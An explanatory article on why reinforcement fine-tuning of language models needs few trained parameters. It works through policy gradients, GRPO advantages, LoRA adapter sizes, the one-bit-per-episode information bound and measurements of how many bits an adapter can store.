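# Bits of information per episode and the small number of parameters that reinforcement fine-tuning needs

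## What are an episode, a reward and a low-rank adapter?

Reinforcement fine-tuning trains a language model further after its initial training on text. The model writes an answer to a problem, a program or a second model scores the answer, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring answers more likely. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of added ones, called an adapter. *LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 article by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, reported that even rank-1 adapters, the smallest kind, learned as much from reinforcement learning as retraining the whole model did. The article's proposed explanation is that a score contains very little information. Most experiments on the subject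 use open models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and mathematics problems, so it is largely unknown whether the results hold for larger models and other tasks.

### The model as a policy

A language model takes a text and returns the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. A token is a word or part of a word. To produce an answer, software draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. It stops when it draws a special stop token or the answer reaches a length limit.

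In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is whatever chooses actions. Here the policy is the language model, and each action is the next token. An *episode* (or rollout) is one complete attempt, from the prompt to the final answer. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that a robot's surroundings can respond unpredictably to what it does, whereas the next state of a text is just the old text with one more token on the end. All the randomness in an episode therefore comes from how the model samples tokens.

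Since the draws come one after another, the probability of a whole answer $y$ to a problem $x$ is the product of its token probabilities, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\theta$ stands for its weights.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the standard paradigm for training models after pretraining, according to *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026). A program called a verifier checks the model's answer to determine the reward. In the formal statement of *Bellman Policy Optimization* (2026), this check happens once, after the last token. *Beyond the Best Guess* describes the usual reward as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, sometimes with a small bonus for following the required format. A solution may run to thousands of tokens, and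 a reward of 0 does not show which of them were wrong.

### The policy gradient

Training should raise the expected reward, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(y)]$, the average over problems and over the answers the model would give. Ordinary gradient methods need to know how the reward changes when the weights change slightly, and a program that outputs "right" or "wrong" has no slope to follow. Policy-gradient methods get round this by differentiating the probabilities instead. The reward of any particular answer is fixed; the weights only affect how often the model gives that answer. From the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$ it follows that

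$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

and one can estimate the right-hand side by sampling answers and averaging. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, reads the formula as a product of two parts. The gradient of the log-probability is the direction in weight space that makes the answer more likely, and the number in front of it measures how good the answer was.

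With rewards of 0 and 1, this raw version pushes up correct answers and does nothing about wrong ones. It is also very noisy. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$, for instance the average reward, and to use the difference, the *advantage*, in place of the reward. If the baseline does not depend on the answer in question, the subtraction leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible answers always sum to 1 and the gradient of a constant is zero. The update from one episode is then

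$$\Delta\theta = \eta \cdot \text{Adv} \cdot \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad \text{Adv} = R(y) - b$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero leaves the weights where they were. This is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, and most of the methods now in use are elaborations of it.

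The model computes its probabilities from a raw score for each token in the vocabulary. Suppose it gives the token "8" a probability of 0.25 and then samples "8". The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the scores is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 for "8" and, for every other token, minus that token's own probability. An advantage of +0.5 halves these numbers, so the update pushes the score of "8" up by 0.375 units and the score of a rival with probability 0.4 down by 0.2. An advantage of −0.5 reverses every sign. The model and its sampled answer determine the relative changes in the scores, and the advantage sets their overall sign and size.

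### One GRPO group by hand

In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard method, a second network learns to predict the reward, and its prediction serves as the baseline. This network is typically about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which removes the second network. GRPO samples several answers to the same problem and uses their average reward as the baseline.

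Say the problem is 17 × 24, which is 408, and the model makes four attempts.

| Attempt | Final answer | Reward | Reward minus group mean (0.5) | Divided by standard deviation (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 408 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 2 | 398 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | 418 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 4 | 408 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |

Every token of the first attempt gets the factor +0.5, even those in unnecessary steps on the way to the right answer, and every token of the second gets −0.5, even those in correct steps. If all four attempts had been right, or all four wrong, each reward would have equaled the mean, so all four advantages would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the group.

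The last column shows the original GRPO, which also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This doubles every advantage in the example, but the factor differs between groups, so the division changes how much weight each problem gets. If one attempt in sixteen succeeds, its advantage is 0.94 after subtracting the mean and 3.9 after the division, whereas a correct attempt in an evenly split group gets 1 after the division. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified this as a bias towards problems that are too easy or too hard, and its variant, Dr. GRPO, only subtracts the mean. Lambert is less sure that the bias is all bad, since a rare success on a hard problem may be exactly the episode we want the model to learn from. Thinking Machines subtracted the mean without dividing, so the fourth column shows the advantages that matter for the bit count.

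(A purist would object that each answer's own reward enters the group mean, so the baseline is not quite independent of the answer. Averaging only the other three rewards gives advantages of plus and minus 0.67 instead of 0.5. The two versions differ by a constant factor, which a change of step size absorbs.)

Full GRPO also limits the incentive to change a token's probability on any one batch and penalizes drifting far from the starting model. Neither adds information about how good an answer is. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question and raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, which contains competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems. It scored the answers with a trained reward model, whereas later RLVR work uses a verifier.

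Giving every token the same credit is crude, and some methods try to improve on it. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shifted credit towards tokens where the model's top two candidates had close probabilities. Its 2-billion-parameter model beat plain GRPO by an average of 6.55 points across six competition-mathematics benchmarks, but it also wrote answers two to three times longer, and the experiments do not separate the effect of the credit shift from that of the longer answers. The method gets its token-level detail from the model's own probabilities, and the verifier still supplies one number per answer. Process supervision, by contrast, scores each step of the reasoning separately, and in *DeepSeekMath* it did better than scoring the final result alone.

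### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) starts from example answers that someone else has written, whether people or another model. It raises the log-probability of each example,

$$\max_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

so every token is a target. At each position the example names one token out of the whole vocabulary as the one to predict, and an example of a thousand tokens makes a thousand such corrections.

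*DeepSeekMath* writes both SFT and GRPO as a sum of log-probability gradients with a coefficient on each token. In SFT the coefficient is always 1. In GRPO, leaving aside the drift penalty, it is the advantage. Rejection sampling fine-tuning is a hybrid in which the model answers the questions, a checker discards the wrong answers, and the model trains on the rest with coefficient 1.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning differ in where the text comes from. An SFT example can contain a step the model would almost never have produced, and the gradient directly makes that step more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the text itself, so the score is the only information from outside. The claim that a model learns about one bit per episode comes from this difference.

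### Low-rank adaptation

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Full fine-tuning may change every entry of every matrix. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to freeze each matrix $W$ and to train a correction made of two thin ones:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

If $W$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, then $B$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns. The number $r$ is the *rank*. The constant $\alpha$ scales the correction; Thinking Machines used $\alpha = 32$. Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so the product $BA$ is zero and the adapted model starts out identical to the original. After training, one can add the correction to $W$ and run the model at its original speed.

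For an $m$ by $n$ matrix, the two thin matrices of a rank-$r$ adapter have $(m + n)r$ entries in total. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries, while its rank-1 adapter has 4,096 + 4,096 = 8,192, or one trained number for every 2,048 in the original. A rank-16 adapter has 131,072 entries, still under 1% of the original number.

At rank 1, $A$ is a single row and $B$ is a single column. Multiplying $A$ by the input gives one number, and the adapter adds $B$, scaled by that number, to the output. The correction therefore depends on one feature of the input and moves the output along one line. The product $BA$ is still a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so training these few parameters can change all 16.8 million weights at once, though not independently of one another.

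Hu and colleagues hypothesized that fine-tuning needs only low-rank changes. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, they found that a rank of one or two could suffice where the full rank was 12,288. Their tests used supervised training. According to *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, a 2026 survey by Li, Zhang and Giannakis, LoRA has since become the standard way to fine-tune large models with limited computing resources.

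### Bits, entropy and mutual information

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. When they are not, the likelier answer tells one less and the unlikelier answer more: an outcome of probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits. The *entropy* of a random outcome is the average of this quantity,

$$H(X) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because its tosses are easier to predict, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. A reward of 1 or 0 is like a coin toss in which the probability of heads is the model's pass rate (the probability that a sampled answer is correct).

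Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. It does not measure how much the outcome reveals about something else, and that second quantity is *mutual information*:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

Mutual information is the uncertainty about $X$ minus the average uncertainty that remains once one knows $Y$. Suppose a friend picks at random between the fair coin and the coin that lands heads nine times in ten, tosses it once and reports the result. Heads comes up 70% of the time overall, so the report has an entropy of 0.88 bits. Most of that comes from the randomness of the toss. Someone who knew which coin it was would still face 0.73 bits of uncertainty on average, so the report carries only 0.15 bits about the choice of coin. Mutual information can never exceed the entropy of either quantity, and it is often much lower.

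In reinforcement fine-tuning, an answer of several thousand tokens receives a single number as its reward. Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter model on such rewards, using a rank-1 adapter on each weight matrix, and matched the accuracy of full fine-tuning on mathematics problems. Are so few trained weights enough because the reward carries so little information, and how can such a small update change the model's behaviour so much?

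## Why would one episode teach only about one bit?

Since the model writes its own answers, the verifier's 1 or 0 is the only new information in an episode, and a binary value carries at most one bit. Thinking Machines turned this observation into a short proof about the weight update.

### From the reward to the update

The proof treats the reward function $R$ as the unknown. $R$ is the rule by which the verifier accepts some answers and rejects others. An observer who does not know the rule can still assign probabilities to the candidates. The observer does know the history $h$, meaning the current weights and all earlier answers and rewards. How much does one more update reduce the observer's uncertainty about $R$? In symbols, that is $I(G;R \mid h)$, where $G$ is the update from one episode without the step size:

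$$G = S \cdot \text{Adv}, \qquad S = \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

$S$ is the direction that makes the sampled answer more likely.

Training computes $G$ from $S$ and the advantage, and a calculation cannot add information that its inputs lack. This principle is the *data processing inequality*, and here it gives

$$I(G;R \mid h) \le I\big((S,\text{Adv});R \mid h\big)$$

By the chain rule for mutual information, the right-hand side is the sum of what $S$ reveals and what the advantage reveals to someone who has already seen $S$:

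$$I\big((S,\text{Adv});R \mid h\big) = I(S;R \mid h) + I(\text{Adv};R \mid S,h)$$

The model drew its answer using only its weights and a random number generator. The weights are part of the history and the random numbers have nothing to do with the verifier, so $S$ reveals nothing new about $R$ and $I(S;R \mid h)$ is zero. The remaining term cannot exceed the entropy of the advantage, because nothing reveals more than its own entropy. Hence

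$$I(G;R \mid h) \le H(\text{Adv})$$

With a reward of 1 or 0 and a fixed baseline, the advantage can take only two values, so its entropy is at most one bit, regardless of the model's size.

In the 17 × 24 example, an observer who cannot multiply might consider 398, 408, 418 and 428 equally likely, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. If the model answers 408, a reward of 1 would leave no uncertainty, while a reward of 0 would leave three candidates, or 1.58 bits. The observer gives the 0 a probability of three quarters, so the expected remaining uncertainty is 1.19 bits, and the reward provides 0.81 bits on average. This equals the entropy of an event with a probability of one quarter. The observer is imaginary and used only to count bits. Different starting probabilities would change the 0.81 but could not raise it above 1.

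### Where the limit does not hold

The limit does not apply to some training methods, because the term $I(S;R \mid h)$ in the proof is zero only if the model writes its answer without help from the verifier. An agent that runs its code halfway through an episode and reads the error message gets such help, because what it writes next depends on the test result. Rejection sampling fine-tuning is another exception, because an answer enters the training set only if it passed the check. Each surviving answer can then carry more than one bit, although the average over all sampled answers, including discarded ones, is still at most one.

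The proof also assumes a single advantage for the whole answer. If a grader marks each of $T$ steps as right or wrong, the update contains $T$ separate multipliers and the limit rises to $T$ bits. *SRPO* (2026) applies this reasoning to on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model grades every token that the trained model writes, and estimates that the information per episode is proportional to the answer's length. Redistributing the final reward over the tokens according to the model's own probabilities leaves the limit at one bit, because the history, the answer and the reward determine every token's advantage.

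A reward with $B$ possible values can carry up to $\log_2 B$ bits, which is one bit for a yes-or-no reward and about 3.5 for a whole-number mark from 0 to 10. Group baselines complicate the count. With yes-or-no rewards and a group of four answers, subtracting the group's mean leaves seven possible advantages, which would allow 2.8 bits per answer. The extra 1.8 bits come from the other three rewards, which are included in the mean. The group as a whole still carries at most four bits, because it has only four binary rewards.

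An episode teaches less than the limit when the verifier makes random mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes uncertainty about the environment, which an agent can reduce by learning, from randomness that would remain even if the agent knew the environment perfectly. Suppose a model passes half the time and the verifier gives the wrong verdict in one case out of ten. The reward still has an entropy of 1 bit, but 0.47 bits of that come from the verifier's random mistakes, so at most 0.53 bits are information about which answers are correct.

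Thinking Machines limit their claim to policy gradients. Model-based reinforcement learning, for example, trains an agent to predict what it will observe, and observations can carry much more information than rewards. The agent that Lu and colleagues analyze learns from everything it observes, and the reward is just a score it computes from those observations. In one of their examples, an agent will face one of several known arcade games. If there were 64 equally likely games, the agent would need 6 bits to identify the right one. A single screen image might supply all six, whereas an agent that learned only whether it had won or lost would need at least six episodes.

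### Adding up a run

The chain rule extends the argument from one episode to a whole run of $N$ episodes. The final weights depend on the starting weights, the problems, the random numbers and the rewards, and among these only the rewards depend on $R$. Each reward can add at most its own entropy to what the earlier ones have revealed:

$$I(\theta_N;R \mid \theta_0) \le \sum_{t=1}^{N} H(r_t \mid \text{history}_t) \le N \text{ bits}$$

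The formula counts only what the run adds. Whatever the model already knew about arithmetic sits in $\theta_0$ and costs nothing.

Thinking Machines trained a model on about 10,000 problems from the MATH dataset with 32 attempts at each, so the model could learn at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for the same model has about 3 million parameters. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-Zero trained on 5.3 million episodes, so it could learn at most 5.3 million bits. Thinking Machines predicted from this figure that a low-rank adapter could replicate R1-Zero's training.

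The method of summing goes back to a paper on a different problem, which Maxim Raginsky and Alexander Rakhlin presented in 2009. In the journal version, Raginsky and Rakhlin (2010), in *Information-Based Complexity, Feedback and Dynamics in Convex Programming*, study an algorithm that looks for the minimum of an unknown function by sending queries to an "oracle", which returns noisy information about the function at the chosen point. They pick $n$ candidate functions so different from one another that no point is close to the minimum of two of them. An algorithm that reliably finds the minimum must then have worked out which function it faces, and this takes about $\log_2 n$ bits. If each reply carries at most $C$ bits and the algorithm may fail with probability $\delta$, the number of queries $T$ must satisfy

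$$T \ge \frac{(1-\delta)\log_2 n - 1}{C}$$

With about a million candidates ($2^{20}$), one-bit replies and a 1% chance of failure, this comes to at least 19 queries. The theorem is about convex functions, which are bowl-shaped, and a language model's reward is not a convex function of its weights. But the step that Thinking Machines borrowed, adding up the information from each reply, does not depend on convexity. Raginsky and Rakhlin used it to find the minimum number of queries an algorithm must make, while Thinking Machines used it to find the most that the replies could have taught the algorithm.

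Raginsky and Rakhlin also derive a "law of diminishing returns" for many problems, in which the replies become less informative as the algorithm approaches the minimum. Binary rewards are similar, because a model that nearly always succeeds learns little from one more success.

### Pass rates

For a reward of 1 or 0, the ceiling depends only on the pass rate $p$:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

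| Pass rate | Bits from a success | Bits from a failure | Average bits per episode | Chance that a group of 8 contains both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 57% |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.014 | 0.081 | 7.7% |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.0014 | 0.011 | 0.8% |

An episode can teach at most one bit on average. A success that comes once in a thousand episodes provides about ten bits, but each of the 999 failures provides almost none. Pass rates of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 give the same averages as 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, with successes and failures swapped.

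The table also suggests why this kind of training starts from a model that has already learned a lot. A model that had to guess one token out of 100,000 would get 0.0002 bits per attempt and would need about 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. Thinking Machines note that a model with a pass rate of exactly zero would learn nothing.

The size of the update is not proportional to the number of bits an outcome carries. Subtracting the mean reward gives a success an advantage of 0.9 at a pass rate of 0.1 and 0.999 at a pass rate of 0.001. The rarer success carries three times as many bits but moves the weights only slightly further.

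In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues at Baidu (2026) tried to exploit the peak in reward entropy at a 50% pass rate. With eight attempts per problem, a group with four successes has a reward entropy of 1 bit per attempt, a group with two has 0.81, and a group with one has 0.54. When the model mostly failed a problem, the team made the problem easier by giving the model the opening of one of its own successful attempts to continue. When it mostly solved a problem, they made the problem harder by giving it the opening of a failed attempt. Training used only what the model wrote after the opening. A 14-billion-parameter model learning to fix software bugs reached the ordinary method's best score after 170 steps instead of 300. On competition mathematics, a 4-billion-parameter model came within the margin of variation of the ordinary method's best score after 140 steps instead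 of 230.

That fits the formula, but other quantities peak at 50% too. The number of success-failure pairs in a group does, and so does the average squared advantage, which governs how strongly the group pushes on the weights. The experiment cannot tell which of them matters. It does suggest that easy problems waste as much as hard ones. When the team corrected only the hard groups, the 4-billion-parameter model's training score converged after 186 steps, against 211 for the ordinary method, and when it corrected both kinds, after 110. (The comparisons average several evaluations of each checkpoint, not several independent training runs, so small differences mean little.)

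### Several attempts at one problem

Counting one bit per attempt overstates what a group of attempts can teach. Suppose the verifier accepts an answer only if it ends in a secret symbol, which is equally likely to be any of $V$ symbols. The model makes $K$ attempts, which end in $M$ distinct symbols. Either one of the $M$ is right or none is, so there are only $M+1$ possible outcomes, and the group carries at most $\log_2(M+1)$ bits. Eight attempts with eight different endings carry at most about 3.2 bits, not 8. If the eight attempts have only two different endings, the maximum is about 1.6 bits.

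Even this is optimistic when the model is guessing blindly. With probability $M/V$ the group contains the secret symbol and all uncertainty disappears; otherwise $V-M$ candidates remain. The exact amount of information is therefore

$$I = \log_2 V - \frac{V-M}{V}\log_2(V-M)$$

For 1,000 symbols and 8 distinct guesses, this is 9.97 − 0.992 × 9.95, or about 0.09 bits for the entire group. In more than 99% of cases, the observer learns only that eight of the thousand candidates were wrong.

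The same reasoning lowers the upper bound for the MATH run. If each problem has exactly one acceptable final answer and the verifier checks nothing else, 32 attempts at a problem carry at most $\log_2 33$, or 5.04 bits. For 10,000 problems, that is about 50,000 bits instead of Thinking Machines' figure of 320,000. The lower bound supports their conclusion.

It also shows that a model can keep learning from rewards that give the observer no new information. Once 408 has passed, the observer can predict the reward of every later attempt at 17 × 24 from its final answer, so those rewards reveal nothing more about the verifier. The model may still get the problem right only half the time, and each reward may look like a fair coin toss to someone who has not seen the answer. Training can still use these rewards, since every further success makes the model a little more likely to answer 408. An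 ideal learner would need only one success, but a policy-gradient method may need many because it takes small steps.

### The comparison with worked examples

Supervised fine-tuning seems to offer far more information, which Thinking Machines estimated to be proportional to the number of tokens. A language model's loss on typical datasets is around 1 bit per token, so someone with the model would need about 1,000 more bits to reconstruct a 1,000-token answer exactly. By this measure, reinforcement learning gets about a thousandth as much information per token. The contrast is older than language-model fine-tuning. In a slide, the AI researcher LeCun (2017) put reinforcement learning at "a few bits for some samples" and supervised learning at 10 to 10,000 bits per sample. Two essays also start from this contrast, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for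 Frontier Models*, on the economics of such training, and *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), on its success.

But most of those thousand bits specify wording. Ahmad Beirami, a machine-learning researcher, replied to the article that a correct example carries $\log_2(1/\alpha)$ bits, where $\alpha$ is the chance that a sampled answer is correct. Suppose there are $m$ equally likely answers, the verifier accepts a share $\alpha$ of them, and someone supplies one of the accepted answers at random. An observer who does not know the verifier has $\log_2 m$ bits of uncertainty about which answer it will be, while one who knows the verifier has $\log_2(\alpha m)$ bits. The difference, $\log_2(1/\alpha)$, is what the example reveals about the verifier. If one answer in eight is correct, an example carries 3 bits, regardless of its length.

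The number of bits can still depend on length through $\alpha$. If every one of $T$ tokens has to be right, and the model gets each right with probability $q$, then $\alpha = q^T$ and the example carries $T\log_2(1/q)$ bits, which grows with length as Thinking Machines said. The disagreement is mostly about what the example is meant to teach. The per-token count is relevant when the goal is to make a model reproduce a particular style or text. For mathematics with a checked final answer, Beirami's count is the fair comparison because both it and the one-bit limit measure information about the verifier. Thinking Machines also say that the bits needed to memorize a dataset overestimate what a model needs to generalize from it.

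Beirami's count also assumes that a correct example is already available. Finding one by sampling from the model takes about $1/\alpha$ attempts. At a pass rate of 0.001, that is a thousand attempts at 0.011 bits each, or about 11 bits in total, close to the 10 bits that the example itself carries. The advantage of supervised learning is therefore that someone who already knows the answer provides it.

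A correct label provides at least as much information on average as a reward for a guess, because anyone who has the label can work out the reward for every possible guess. Suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and these match the true odds. Learning the right answer provides 1.49 bits on average, while sampling a guess from the same probabilities and learning whether it is right provides 0.91. Comparing the $-\log_2 p$ bits of a correct label with the $H(p)$ bits of a reward can wrongly reverse this order. At a pass rate of 0.9, that comparison gives 0.15 bits for supervised learning and 0.47 for reinforcement learning. The first figure covers only the outcome in which the label is the model's most probable answer, while the second is an average over all outcomes.

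With only two possible answers, the reward gives the same information as the label, because "wrong" means that the other answer is right. The difference grows with the number of possible answers. For four equally likely answers, the label gives 2 bits and the reward gives 0.81. For a thousand, the label gives 10 bits and the reward gives 0.011.

Training on more bits does not guarantee a better model. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites both LeCun's and Schulman's counts, and reports that reinforcement learning outperformed supervised training on a teacher's answers. One explanation it considers is that imitation makes the model cover the teacher's full range of answers, while a binary reward treats all correct answers alike and lets the model concentrate on some of them.

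### One bit and eight billion numbers

In full fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model, the gradient is a list of eight billion numbers, but the verifier's reply contributes only one bit to it. Once the model has produced its answer, anyone with the model can compute $S$ in full, even before the verifier replies. With a fixed baseline of 0.5, the only two possible updates are $+0.5\,S$ and $-0.5\,S$, and the reward determines which one is applied.

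The same reasoning applies to the entire run. If we kept the starting model, the problems, the training code, the random seed and an ordered list of the rewards, we could rerun the training without the verifier by reading each reward from the list. On hardware that repeats its calculations exactly, this would produce the same final weights. For the MATH run, the list would take up 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes.

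The limit on information doesn't restrict how far the weights move. Doubling the step size doubles every update but leaves the rewards from that batch unchanged. A single reward also doesn't identify the tokens that earned it, though averages over many attempts can. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) describes this in terms of the bits that an answer still "owes", which is $-\log_2 p$ if its current chance of success is $p$. With a pass rate of 1/8, an answer starts out owing three bits, and a step that raises the chance to 1/2 leaves one. Averaged over many attempts, the policy gradient credits each token with the change it causes in the chance of success. This credit is only roughly proportional to the reduction in bits. Going from 1/8 to 1/4 and going from 1/4 to 1/2 each remove one bit, but the second earns twice the credit.

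In the thought experiment, two runs with the same verifier but different seeds sample different answers and end with different weights. The weights therefore also carry information about the random draws, which can amount to hundreds of bits per answer. The proof limits only the information the weights can hold about the verifier, so by this reasoning a small adapter is large enough only if it can do without most of the noise. The 40 kilobytes are also instructions for rebuilding the weights by rerunning the training, and short instructions can produce a result that no rank-1 matrix can express.

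## How many bits can an adapter hold, and how many does reinforcement learning store?

The bit count can explain why a small adapter is enough only if the adapter can store everything the model could learn from the rewards. In Thinking Machines' MATH run, that was at most 320,000 bits, or one per attempt. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question. That makes 5,324,800 episodes, and at one bit each, the rewards come to 5.3 million bits, or 666 kilobytes. Over the same run, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

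R1-Zero's reward was the sum of a reward for correctness and a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags. If each part is 0 or 1, the sum has three possible values, which raises the ceiling from 1 bit per episode to $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits. The ceiling for the whole run is then 8.4 million bits. The real total was probably much lower, since the format reward carries no information once the model always uses the tags.

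### Counting a rank-1 adapter

Llama-3.1-8B, the model in the MATH run, passes each token through 32 blocks. Each block has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, or MLP, which works on each token separately. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the sizes. Each token enters a block as a list of 4,096 numbers, which the MLP expands to 14,336. The attention part has 32 query heads of 128 numbers each but only 8 key heads and 8 value heads, so the key and value matrices each have 1,024 outputs. At rank 1, the adapter for a matrix has one trained number per input and one per output.

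| Matrix | Inputs | Outputs | Rank-1 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention: query | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Attention: key | 4,096 | 1,024 | 5,120 |
| Attention: value | 4,096 | 1,024 | 5,120 |
| Attention: output | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| MLP: gate | 4,096 | 14,336 | 18,432 |
| MLP: up | 4,096 | 14,336 | 18,432 |
| MLP: down | 14,336 | 4,096 | 18,432 |
| One block | | | 81,920 |

The 32 blocks have 2,621,440 trained parameters, about one for every 3,000 weights in the model. Two thirds of these trained parameters are in the MLP. Thinking Machines reports a total of 3 million. Its published counts for rank 256 match this calculation only if it also adapted the output layer, which turns the last list of 4,096 numbers into scores for about 128,000 tokens. At rank 1, that layer adds 132,000 parameters, bringing the total to 2.75 million.

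Thinking Machines compare 3 million parameters with 320,000 bits and point out that the first number is almost ten times the second. Because the units differ, the comparison depends on how many bits a parameter can store.

### Measuring capacity with random tokens

A weight stored as a 16-bit number takes up 16 bits on disk, but training can't put 16 bits of useful information into it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much training can put in by training small models on random tokens. On ordinary text, a model gets better at predicting its training data both by storing the text and by learning the language, and the two are hard to separate. A random sequence has no pattern to learn, so a model that predicts it better than chance must have stored something about it.

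The team drew 64 tokens for each sequence from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, can write down a text to which the model gives probability $p(x)$ in about $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits. This is the text's *codelength*, and the number of memorized bits is the saving:

$$m(x) = 704 - \big(-\log_2 p(x)\big)$$

If the trained model gives every token of a sequence a probability of one half, the sequence compresses to 64 bits and the model has memorized the other 640 bits. The total memorized is the sum of these savings over all training sequences. When the experiment is repeated with more and more sequences, the total eventually stops rising, and that plateau is the model's capacity.

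For models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters, the plateau came at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing the weights as 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits hold no information.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured capacity by training models on biographies of fictional people. Each person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer were picked at random, which comes to about 47 bits per person. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 after 100 exposures. Rounding the weights to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Thinking Machines took its estimate of 2 bits per parameter from these experiments.

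The number of bits a parameter can hold varies. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) trained small models on random labels and measured 0.78 bits per parameter. Even at that rate, a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B would hold 2 million bits, six times the upper limit for the MATH run.

### The capacity of LoRA adapters

All these figures are for models trained from scratch, where every weight can adapt to the data. An adapter can influence the output only through a frozen network. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) repeated the random-token test with adapters. Most of its measurements used a frozen model of 2.2 million parameters, small enough to train adapters on it for 256,000 steps.

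| Trained part | Trained parameters | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| Rank 16, all matrices | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| Rank 5, MLP only | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| Rank 3, all matrices | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| Rank 1, all matrices | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| Rank 8, attention only | 37,000 | 2.03 |

The rank-16 adapter shows the plateau clearly. After 128,000 steps, it had stored 620,000 bits of a 1.4-million-bit dataset, 620,000 bits of one twice as large, and 653,000 bits of one four times as large. It saved almost no bits on sequences outside its training data.

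Adapters with higher rank store more per parameter, so total storage grows slightly faster than the rank, roughly as $r^{1.13}$. *How LoRA Remembers?* (2026) also found a power law in the rank for adapters on Qwen3-8B, but its exponent is not directly comparable because the paper measured how much training lowered the loss on the memorized text.

An adapter's capacity also depends on where it is placed. With nearly the same number of parameters, an MLP adapter stored one and a half times as much as an attention adapter. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters, it stored more than four times as much (2.27 bits per parameter against 0.53). Tan and colleagues suggest that this is because an MLP adapter changes the model's state at a token directly, while an attention adapter works through averages over earlier tokens. Thinking Machines found that attention-only adapters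 also did worse in reinforcement learning on MATH. Reinforcement learning has so few bits to store that limited capacity may not explain that result.

The larger pretrained models were harder to measure. Qwen2.5-0.5B initially assigns such low probabilities to random tokens that it needs 1,068 bits to encode a 704-bit sequence. An adapter must first remove the extra 364 bits before anything counts as stored. Even so, a rank-1 adapter on this model reached 2.22 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps and 2.53 after 64,000, and the figure was still rising. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the largest model in the study, it was 2.00 after 16,000 steps. The estimate of 2 bits per parameter therefore holds for rank-1 adapters, at least at this scale.

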